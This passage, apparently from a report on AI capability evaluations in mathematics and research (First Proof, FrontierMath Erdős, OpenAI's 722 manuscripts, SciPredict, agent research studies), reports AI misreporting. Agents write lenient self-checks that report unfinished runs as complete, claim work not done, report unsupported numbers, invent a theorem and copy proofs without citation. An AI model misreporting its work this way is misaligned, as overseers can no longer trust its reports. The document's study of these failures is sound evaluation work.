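Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's cost per correct proof fell from $531 in June to $210, and the cost for OpenAI's model, entered directly, fell from $23 to about $5. The June problems were different, so part of the fall may come from an easier batch, though the longer limit on human proofs is no reason to expect easier problems.

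A harness can also lower a model's score. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra, the same base model as OpenAI's direct entry, together with a second model, and got three fewer proofs right. Its result is weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do, but if MerLean had been the only entry to use that model, readers might easily have taken four out of ten for the model's level.

Siege declined half of the problems and received zero for each. If every correct proof earned 1 point and every wrong one lost 1 point, a system should submit a proof only if it estimates a better than even chance that the proof is correct. Under this scheme, ProofCouncil would have 8 points, GPT-6 Astra 4, Siege 1, MerLean −2 and Humanize −10. Siege would overtake MerLean despite solving fewer problems. The real marks were averages that could fall anywhere on the scale, so these totals are only an illustration.

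The number of correct proofs matters more than the number of wrong ones for forecasting what AI systems can prove at all. Siege's score may understate what Claude Opus 5.5 can prove, because nobody saw what it would have written for the other five problems. A mathematician who has to check every proof would also care about the number of wrong ones. In June, grading 39 submissions took 30 experts, who rejected 19 of them.

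Correct proofs were often not publishable. Of the three June solutions that adapted a contributor's published proof, two copied even its labels without citing it. The organizers wrote that a human who did this would be accused of plagiarism. By October, referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's proofs still received a negative average mark for exposition.

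Single queries to public models produced two correct proofs in February, five in June and seven in October. These counts are not strictly comparable, because the three batches had no problems in common and the first was not formally graded. The upward trend is still hard to dispute, since the models improved while the organizers were accepting longer proofs.

### The open-weight entry

Humanize, built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was the first entry to use an open-weight model. The entry cost about $2,000 in total, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. Referees thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Kimi K3 came out in the summer of 2026, so on this judgment an open-weight model still trailed a commercial one that was at least six months older. First Proof contrasts this with the lag of about four months that Epoch AI measured across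 general benchmarks in May.

The gap is probably real, but one entry is not enough to measure it. Kimi K3 was tested only inside the Humanize harness, and MerLean's result shows how much a harness can lower its base model's performance. Humanize also ran without web search, while the systems with the most correct proofs all had it. Running Kimi K3 inside ProofCouncil, or GPT-6 Astra inside Humanize, would have separated the model's effect from the harness's. The comparison with GPT-5.2 Pro is also an impression, because the older model was not tested in the October examination.

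A score of zero also cannot show how far behind a system is, because a model that is close to solving several problems gets the same score as one that understands none of them. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in its fourth batch, in the first half of January 2027, to study how they fail.

### A later run without referees

After the October results came out, Jiang and colleagues tried the same ten problems on Ansatz, their harness built on GPT-6 Astra. They turned off web search and kept the published answers away from the system. Ansatz solved eight problems within its initial time limit and a ninth after they lifted the limit. Its score isn't directly comparable to ProofCouncil's nine, because ProofCouncil had 24 hours and human referees. For Ansatz, a second language model checked whether its stated results agreed with the published ones, and nobody reviewed the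 proofs.

ChatGPT-5.5 Pro's failure on the random string shows why this matters, because its answer would probably have passed a comparison of final statements. Jiang and colleagues also give some evidence about how reliable AI checking is. In one experiment, a version of the system checked its own intermediate claims, and a fresh AI checker then rejected 20 of the 206 accepted claims it re-examined. The researchers did not choose the 206 at random, so this rejection rate of about 10% is not an estimate of the overall error rate, and the second checker can also be wrong. But a long proof may depend on dozens of such claims, and one false claim can invalidate it.

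### Unseen questions need not be hard

Other mathematicians have written larger sets of new problems. SOOHAK (Son and colleagues, 2026) has 439, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 30% on its challenge set. The First Proof organizers screened their February questions with models of the same generation, so the score measures models from around the turn of the year and does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would do.

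SOOHAK also has a separate test of flawed problems, on which the right response is to point out the flaw rather than produce an answer. First Proof shows why this is worth measuring separately. In June, Momus twice set out to prove a false statement, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro invented a theorem when it could not find a proof. Mathematicians' questions are often wrong at first, because nobody yet knows which statements are true. An assistant that always produces a proof is therefore of limited use, and an ordinary test of solvable problems cannot detect this weakness.

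By contrast, the strongest models did well on *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Balakin and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes it as 100 research-level questions, each with a unique and well-defined answer, from 49 mathematicians. The contributors did not adjust their questions to make models fail.

The two benchmarks differ in more than one way, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of how their makers chose the questions. The contrast does fit what one would expect, because keeping a question secret prevents a model from recalling the answer but doesn't make the question difficult. Much of researchers' routine mathematics consists of applying known methods to a case that nobody has written down, and a model that knows the methods can do this without having seen the case. If question writers keep revising until the models fail, they remove this kind of work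 from the test.

First Proof falls between these approaches. In June its organizers wanted problems that no standard approach would solve, and the screening models had failed on all ten, but the organizers did not rewrite problems to make the models fail. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro then solved five. A somewhat stronger model with more time can evidently solve a problem that several models failed to solve in 30 minutes, so a low screening score would have been a bad forecast even for the following month.

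The form of the answer probably matters too. The Leipzig questions ask for a final answer rather than a proof, so a model can score high on them and still have a much lower success rate in First Proof. By October, however, ProofCouncil was getting nine out of ten even on unpublished proofs, which clearly shows that a blind score can be high.

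## Tests whose answers did not exist when the model was trained

Mathematicians had already solved the First Proof problems in private. Tests built on open problems, or on discoveries published after the training cutoff, protect best against memorization because no training document could have contained the answers.

A failure on an open problem is difficult to interpret because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Discoveries made after the model was trained have known answers by the time of the test, but scientists usually made them by running experiments, whereas the model has to predict the result without one.

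The problem also has to be unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed. This literature search was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

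### Open problems that a program can check

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and has since grown to 50. There is no answer key, so each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem is to find a polynomial whose symmetries form a group called M23. A computer can quickly check any candidate, but nobody knows how to find a correct one. Other problems require an algorithm that works for every whole number, and the verifier runs it on a selection of large ones. Passing is strong evidence that the algorithm is right, but not a proof.

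Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit this format. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI systems may turn out to be unusually good at the kind of problem that fits. Verifiers can also be faulty. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

The contributors guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need to have a 50% chance of solving each problem. The shortest guess was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, and they stressed that the guesses might be no better than noise. Their caution seems justified, since even measured human effort was a poor predictor of which First Proof problems AI systems could solve.

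*FrontierMath Erdős* reports Epoch AI's estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. A perfect solver would therefore score between 60% and 90%, and nobody can tell which failures were unavoidable.

When someone solves a problem, Epoch AI removes it from the set because later models could look up the published solution. Every system so far has failed the remaining problems, so a later model's score on them would understate its progress. Epoch AI recommends conclusions about the level of problem that AI has reached rather than offering a score for comparing models. For instance, one could conclude that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but has not yet produced a major advance.

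In early trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but showed little promise on the open problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped trying. Stopping for that reason is partly an elicitation failure, and it would be less likely on an unpublished problem that the model had no reason to treat as famous.

### The Erdős set

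In September 2026 Epoch AI released a second set, made up of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from his catalog as especially interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

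The model must write its answer in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It may prove or disprove the conjecture, which removes most of the doubt about whether the task can be solved, though a conjecture could in principle be impossible to settle either way from Lean's axioms. The model has no internet access but can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

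Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra's budget was accidentally larger than the others'. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Epoch AI later excluded a third solution because it had cost $405 at the real prices.

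Astra's five successes, counting Epoch AI's additional attempts with larger budgets, differed in how reliably the model could repeat them.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

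Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its two official successes were probably not luck. But the results for 548 and 571 show that a single attempt can easily miss a problem that a model sometimes solves. A model with a one-in-three chance on each of three conjectures and no chance on the rest would score zero in about 30% of runs. The four zeros are therefore good evidence that those models rarely solve such problems at this budget, but they don't show that the models never could.

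All of Astra's attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Most of the extra money went to conjectures that Astra never solved.

The Lean requirement makes the test harder because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before formalizing it. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A score of 3% may therefore substantially understate how often Astra can find the mathematical argument.

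*FrontierMath Erdős* reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by October 29, many of them from a single release by OpenAI. A forecaster who expected most of the set to stay unsolved for years because of the 3% score would have had to reconsider within two months. But the 17 solutions are not a benchmark score, because they come from different solvers who did not work under Epoch AI's limits.

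Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* includes a mathematician's prediction that solutions to the earlier set would come in batches as new models were released, with long gaps in between. If that is right, extending a straight line through a few early scores will produce forecasts that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

The published solutions may also enter the training data of future models. Epoch AI can leave out the solved conjectures and compare all models on the rest, but those are probably harder. Forecasters should therefore compare a new model's score on them with Astra's score on the same conjectures, not with the original 3%.

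### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

AI companies have usually presented their mathematical successes as lists. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, described "a selection of ten results." Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

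On October 6, OpenAI said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. It published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the groups and special cases for another 27%. About 42% have a complete Lean proof.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems (calculated) |
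|---|---|---|
| Any published group of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

All three are approximate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the true success rate may be higher. It may also be lower, because some of the proofs not verified in Lean are likely to be wrong. A few results, including one on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure and may have taken far more computing power.

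The model produced a publishable result on only 9.3% of the problems, but 372 new results would still be an extraordinary output if they hold up. A reader who sees only the list of results could easily think that the model solves most open problems it is given, while the percentage alone could make it seem nearly useless for research.

The success rate is useful for forecasting whether a model will solve a particular problem, but the computing time per success is more useful for forecasting the total output of new mathematics. OpenAI says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If the failed attempts took equally long, each published group of results took about 11 attempts, or 32 hours. That is very little computing for a result that mathematicians had been unable to find, although it leaves out the time people need to check and understand it.

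The success rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and outsiders do not have the full list. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, presumably for a different selection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the problems itself, because those problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the 4,000 problems may include many that the model picked because they suited its methods.

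Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. They would help forecasters more than another list of successes, because other people could judge how hard the problems are and test other models on them. Until then, the 9.3% can't be compared with Astra's 3% on the Erdős set, where the problems were different and every solution had to be in Lean.

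OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that the company revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae still put the number of withdrawals at three. That is 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but it is not an error rate because many of them still await an independent check. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some may contain serious errors.

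A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than an unchecked manuscript, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet done this.

A Lean proof can also differ from the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. The paper's argument, however, needs a separate check.

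### Predicting experiments and discoveries

Open mathematical problems test whether a model can produce a new result. In experimental science, testing whether a model can predict a result takes fewer resources than testing whether it can produce one. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, contains 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology studies published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment, and the model must predict its outcome. Some questions are multiple choice, some require a written prediction, and others require a number within an accepted range.

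The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 25.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 23.0% and GPT-5.2 20.6%. Human experts from the relevant fields scored about 20%, so a model's low score cannot by itself show a weakness specific to AI. Background information chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average.

Newer models have since overtaken these, so the scores describe the frontier as of late 2025. Sehwag and colleagues chose the March 2025 date to fall after the models' training cutoffs, but some of the models came out many months later. If the training data for any of those models included papers published after that date, it could have contained some of the results.

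The experts were much better than the models at knowing when to trust their predictions. They rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, and their accuracy was about 5% on questions they rated infeasible and about 80% on those they rated feasible. The models' accuracy barely changed with their own ratings and stayed around 20% even when they reported high confidence.

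The experts' results also suggest why the scores are so low. If the experts had sorted every question into one of those two groups, an average of 20% would mean that only a fifth of the questions were feasible to predict. This is only a rough illustration, because they used a five-point scale. But many outcomes probably depended on details that no description of the experiment could supply, so even an excellent scientist would probably score far below 100%.

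The models are poor at identifying which of their predictions are correct, and for planning research this is a more serious weakness than their low accuracy. A system that was right only a fifth of the time could save a laboratory a lot of work if it could identify that fifth. A laboratory using the models in this test would still have to run all the experiments.

Models' forecasting skills are uneven in other ways too. On questions about scientific advances in eight disciplines, six frontier models often identified a plausible mechanism for a later advance but were near chance at judging whether an advance was feasible. Their proposed solutions only weakly resembled the ones scientists later found, and the models tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. Giving the models more knowledge from before the cutoff helped only partly.

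*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests a skill closer to choosing a research project. Its 500 tasks about AI research include picking the direction most likely to gain momentum and ranking options for a team's next project. The systems could consult only papers from before a cutoff date, and the researchers compared their choices with what happened afterwards. Research agents were better than simpler systems with document search at supporting their decisions with traceable evidence. But the agents' choices matched later developments only modestly better than those of plain language models, and not on every type of task. The agents sometimes cited relevant papers but drew the wrong conclusion about what would come next.

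Agreement with later developments is also an imperfect measure of judgment. Researchers sometimes follow fashion and neglect a better direction, and an agent that recommended the better one would lose points.

*The Singularity Gate* is a manuscript that lists no authors under its title and has a methods section still marked "To draft." It tests whether five models can predict 104 discoveries that overturned an accepted view in their field. Scores for frontier models cluster between 10% and 25%. It argues that a model that can't predict such findings can't be expected to produce new ones.

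The scoring rule partly explains these low numbers. AI judges give each response up to 5 points for its reasoning and up to 5 for its predicted outcome, then multiply the two. A response that earns 2 points on each scale has 40% of the available points but scores 4 out of 25, or 16%. One that earns 3 points on each has 60% of the available points but scores 36%.

The instructions to the judges matter just as much. In a trial, a stricter definition of good reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.7's average reasoning score from 4.60 to 2.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 4.18 to 2.18, while the outcome scores barely moved. Because the two scores are multiplied, this change would cut the final results by roughly 40–50%. The stricter definition may well be better, since the old one gave credit for general competence, but a percentage that depends so heavily on the prompt's wording can't serve as a threshold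 for AI capability.

The test is also harder because every discovery in it contradicts what most specialists believed. A forecaster who usually sides with the evidence available at the time will usually be wrong here, but might do very well on a random sample of new findings. Specialists would probably score poorly too, but only AI models took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

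### Whether low scores show a limit of the training data

These results may not mean that models can only repeat or rearrange what they have read. The SciPredict experts belong to the professions that make the discoveries, and they predicted only about a fifth of the outcomes. Scientists find new things largely by running experiments and noticing when the results differ from what they expected, and a test that forbids experiments leaves out this part of the work.

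Mathematics provides a more direct counterexample. Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest number in a set of n numbers can be if no two different groups of them have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has this property, and its largest number is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this percentage could not get arbitrarily close to zero. Astra proved that it can, and a computer checked the proof in Lean.

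No training document contained this result, because nobody knew it yet. It is harder to say whether the ideas behind it were new. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. A strict requirement for new ideas would disqualify many papers by human mathematicians too.

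The counterexample is weaker evidence about experimental science. Epoch AI raises the possibility that mathematics, like chess, is unusually easy for AI because it is so formal. A model can check each step of a proof as it goes, but it can't find out how a protein crystallizes without laboratory data. Success on open problems is therefore weak evidence about whether a model will soon make discoveries in biology, as is a low score on SciPredict.

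## Open-ended research tasks judged by experts

The Erdős conjectures are extremely hard, but each one has a precise statement, and a computer can check a proof. Most research projects start without a precisely stated problem or a way for a computer to check the answer.

In 2026, machine-learning researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere were working on AI models that make predictions from tables of data. These predictions can become unreliable when new data differ systematically from the training data, and the researchers wanted a detector for such changes. Building one requires guessing which signals might reveal a change, finding datasets that make a fair test, and deciding how many failures are enough to give up on an idea. No program scores the work along the way. A researcher can do every calculation correctly and still learn nothing if the datasets are too small or too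 artificial to settle the question.

That is roughly what happened when an AI agent tried it.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as a finished but unpublished study without seeing that study. They used two submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was the detector paper, and the other, co-written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them.

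The papers' authors wrote the question for the agent without hinting at promising approaches. They also helped set a computing budget they thought was large enough to answer it. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits, its own virtual computer and access to the open web. It could send drafts to several AI reviewing tools, including a second agent that saw only the finished PDF and a review form.

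The team intervened three times. It repaired a fault in the harness, asked for a rewrite because the first versions were nearly unreadable, and added the sixth day to see how much the agents could improve on the drafts they had submitted and rated a weak reject.

The original authors graded the results on a six-point conference scale. The personas paper got a 2 (reject) and the detector paper got a 1 (strong reject). The detector agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy."

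The agents did the practical work well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed rented machines that kept crashing, and checked their statistics. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. They were also interested in a minor result showing that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

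The agents went wrong when their first ideas ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but when one gave some encouraging results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, largely on the basis of artificial changes to the data. It spent its remaining time, more than 100 hours, building a case that the detector was impossible.

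The two agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its final reports listed many of the flaws that the human graders considered most serious. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI systems can already recognize good research even though they can't produce it.

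The study groups the failures into five kinds: poor judgment about what is worth publishing, uncreative responses to criticism, reluctance to abandon a dead end, a poor sense of time and money, and drift away from instructions. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both of their papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Some of the coauthors attributed the failures to a lack of creativity, and others thought the agents had committed to a conclusion too early.

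Before the runs, 12 collaborators predicted the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, so the rejections were not very surprising. But the collaborators were much too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

### Small samples and graders who knew

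Agents that could succeed on 30% of such questions would still fail two out of two about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The two rejections therefore rule out a high success rate but not a moderate one. The logs are more informative than the grades because they show similar mistakes on two unrelated questions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who helped lead the study, call its findings tentative in their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* and plan to test more papers and newer models. But the method is slow, and their team spent over a hundred hours reading logs.

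The graders are a more awkward problem because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had already spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they published the reviews so that other experts could challenge them.

They also argue that anonymous peer review would be worse. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the ones that get in, the same kind of selective reporting that inflates leaderboard scores.

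The reply is convincing for papers this weak, but it would be much less convincing for a borderline paper, where a grader's preference for their own approach could decide the result. In that case, an outside specialist could grade the human and AI papers on the same question without knowing which was which.

Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly, and they say this could have affected how the study was designed and how the logs were read. They recruited coauthors with other views. Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like people who disagree with them to help run future evaluations.

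Weak elicitation is another possible explanation. Two thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought limitations of the harness might explain a failure, and the OpenClaw fault forced the detector agent to restart its session 14 times. The team therefore repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a real dataset whose data had changed over time or between sources, which the graders of the earlier paper would have welcomed. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. Its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

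One agent underspent and the other overspent, but their results were similar, so a fault in one harness is an unlikely explanation. Elicitation still matters, because pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced papers so poor that the team did not send them to the graders. The task also required a paper, so an agent could not simply say it had nothing to report. The results cover models from mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

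### Fifteen problems with written conditions

Welleck and a large team centered at Carnegie Mellon University tested both of those newer models on many more problems. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes wrong. Another was to replace a rule of thumb in a simulation of atoms with a physically justified formula. About half of the 15 problems were exploratory, like the quantum one, and had no single number to improve.

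The scientists also stated what a successful paper would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 drafted detailed task descriptions and checklists from their statements, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents received all the conditions in advance, along with the original paper, its code and its data. They could use the web and had no time limit, and the testers relaunched an agent up to five times if its work was unfinished.

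These agents had less to decide than the ones in the shadow evaluations because a scientist had already chosen the direction and written down the standard. They mostly had to design the experiments, run them and report them accurately.

To pass, a paper had to be honest, complete and good enough for the scientist, and it had to satisfy every item on the checklist. None of the 135 papers met all these requirements. Only 21 passed all the honesty items, and only one was complete.

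| Agent's model | Papers passing every honesty item (of 15) | Honesty items passed | Other items passed | Median working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% | 1.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 7.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 7.5 hours |
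| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 4.8 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 5.6 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 51.8% | 19.5 hours |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 13.9 hours |

The working times come from *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), an independent analysis of the published judgments. Its counts also imply that each paper was judged on roughly 80 items. If failures were independent, an agent would need a pass rate of about 99.1% per item to have an even chance of producing a perfect paper. Real failures cluster, which lowers the requirement somewhat, but an agent could still improve a great deal and score zero.

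A looser standard separates the agents better. When a paper needed only 90% of the items in a category, GPT-6 Astra met the scientists' conditions for success on four of the 15 problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each met them on three. Five of the nine agents still met them on none.

The judge marked down 128 papers for missing or inadequate records, such as a log for each training run or a dated plan written before the experiments. It marked down only 83 for missing the scientific targets, and the other 52 did not receive that criticism. The records matter because a dated plan lets a reader distinguish a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards. But a forecaster who wants to know whether agents can get scientific results should not read the zero as a count of failed experiments.

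There is also no human score to compare it with. Nobody had published work on these directions, and a capable scientist might also miss a few of 80 requirements.

The team read the logs of 64 runs to see how the agents went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that everything was finished, but based it on the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and later reviews relied on that report.

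In 34 runs, the agent recognized a failure and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, noted that its new method needed too much data and did worse than the old one on all three additional materials, then wrote up those results. This was honest, and scientists do publish negative results, but the task was to find a better method and the agent had no deadline.

The agents with the longest runs were among the weakest, and Welleck found no sign that individual agents did better on the problems where they spent more time. GPT-6 Astra usually stopped after little more than an hour, and nobody knows how much better it would have done if it had been made to continue for a week.

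### The judge and the agents' own logs

GPT-6 Astra, the top-scoring model, also graded all the papers, including its own. It graded each paper four times, and a majority vote decided every item.

To test the grading, the team gave each scientist three unlabeled AI-written papers on the scientist's own problem and asked for criticisms. The automated judge's verdicts matched all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its goal. Among the other points that the checklists covered, they matched about 80% of the points on major weaknesses and 69% of the points on scientific quality and impact. These results support using the judge to check whether a paper meets the scientists' stated conditions, but not to decide whether it is good science.

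Even the perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so a judge that was much too harsh would also have agreed with them. The scientists also commented on the papers rather than the logs, so their comments can't confirm the judge's verdicts on honesty.

In 90 papers the judge found that the text did not match the code, in 85 that reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 that the agent claimed work it had not completed. Typical errors were reporting 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that agents almost never cheated blatantly by typing a result directly into the code and presenting it as computed.

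In their own study of individual numbers, the researchers labeled 256 from 18 submissions by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For instance, one paper reported the old method's accuracy as the new method's. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real values reported for the wrong thing.

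That estimate is probably too generous to the agents. The files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the reported values slightly to make them wrong, 88% still matched an entry in the files. In one example, a reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a step's duration of 1.57 seconds. The cases where an agent confused two methods or two runs are convincing, but simply finding a number in the files is poor evidence that the agent didn't make it up.

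They also repeated the honesty check on 30 papers with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges found the papers by OpenAI's models the most reliable, so GPT-6 Astra's lead probably does not come from favoring its own papers. But the failure rate clearly depends on the judge, so the original finding that 114 of 135 papers failed is a rough figure, although 18 of the 30 failed even with the more lenient judge.

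These findings differ from those of the shadow evaluations partly because the two studies had different standards for honesty. Kirgis and colleagues checked whether Claude Opus 4.8 had misrepresented its experiments to make them look better, and found no sign that it had. All 15 of the same model's papers failed the honesty check here, but a wrong count of training rounds is enough to fail it. Kirgis and colleagues' main agent was also instructed to check the work of its helpers, and it caught five made-up or misreported results before they reached the paper. A similar instruction might prevent many of the errors that Welleck found.

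### A test from inside OpenAI

AI companies have their own unpublished research problems. OpenAI built a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A from bottlenecks in its internal research, and GPT-5.5 reportedly scored 1.7% on it.

OpenAI can read the questions, so this is not a blind benchmark for OpenAI's models. That matters less than usual here because a leak would have raised the score, and the score is low. The more relevant risk is that a developer may prefer a low score on a test of self-improvement, since a high one can bring stricter safety requirements. A weak harness or an overly strict grader would produce a low score. There is no evidence that OpenAI deliberately lowered the score, but outsiders cannot check the answer key or try a better harness.

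A problem becomes a bottleneck only if nobody solves it quickly. When researchers use AI models in their daily work, problems the models can solve at once never become bottlenecks, so new questions of this type would tend to be ones that current models fail. Models could therefore score near zero while doing a growing share of the company's research.

The same underlying model has done much better elsewhere. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as GPT-5.5 with additional parallel computation, passed five of the ten First Proof problems in June. The extra computation may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that a mathematical problem states everything the solver has to work with, while the cause of a failed experiment can be almost anywhere.

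For its next models, OpenAI switched from giving a single score to showing how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, July 2026). This is more useful to forecasters because a curve that is still rising suggests that a model could do better with more computation. OpenAI concluded that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

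The same month, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card omits this. The claim is compatible with the threshold result, since a model can save weeks on well-defined work without being able to run a project. But outsiders cannot verify either one, and anyone who read only the threshold result would probably underestimate how much the model was already contributing.

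### What happens when the instructions disappear

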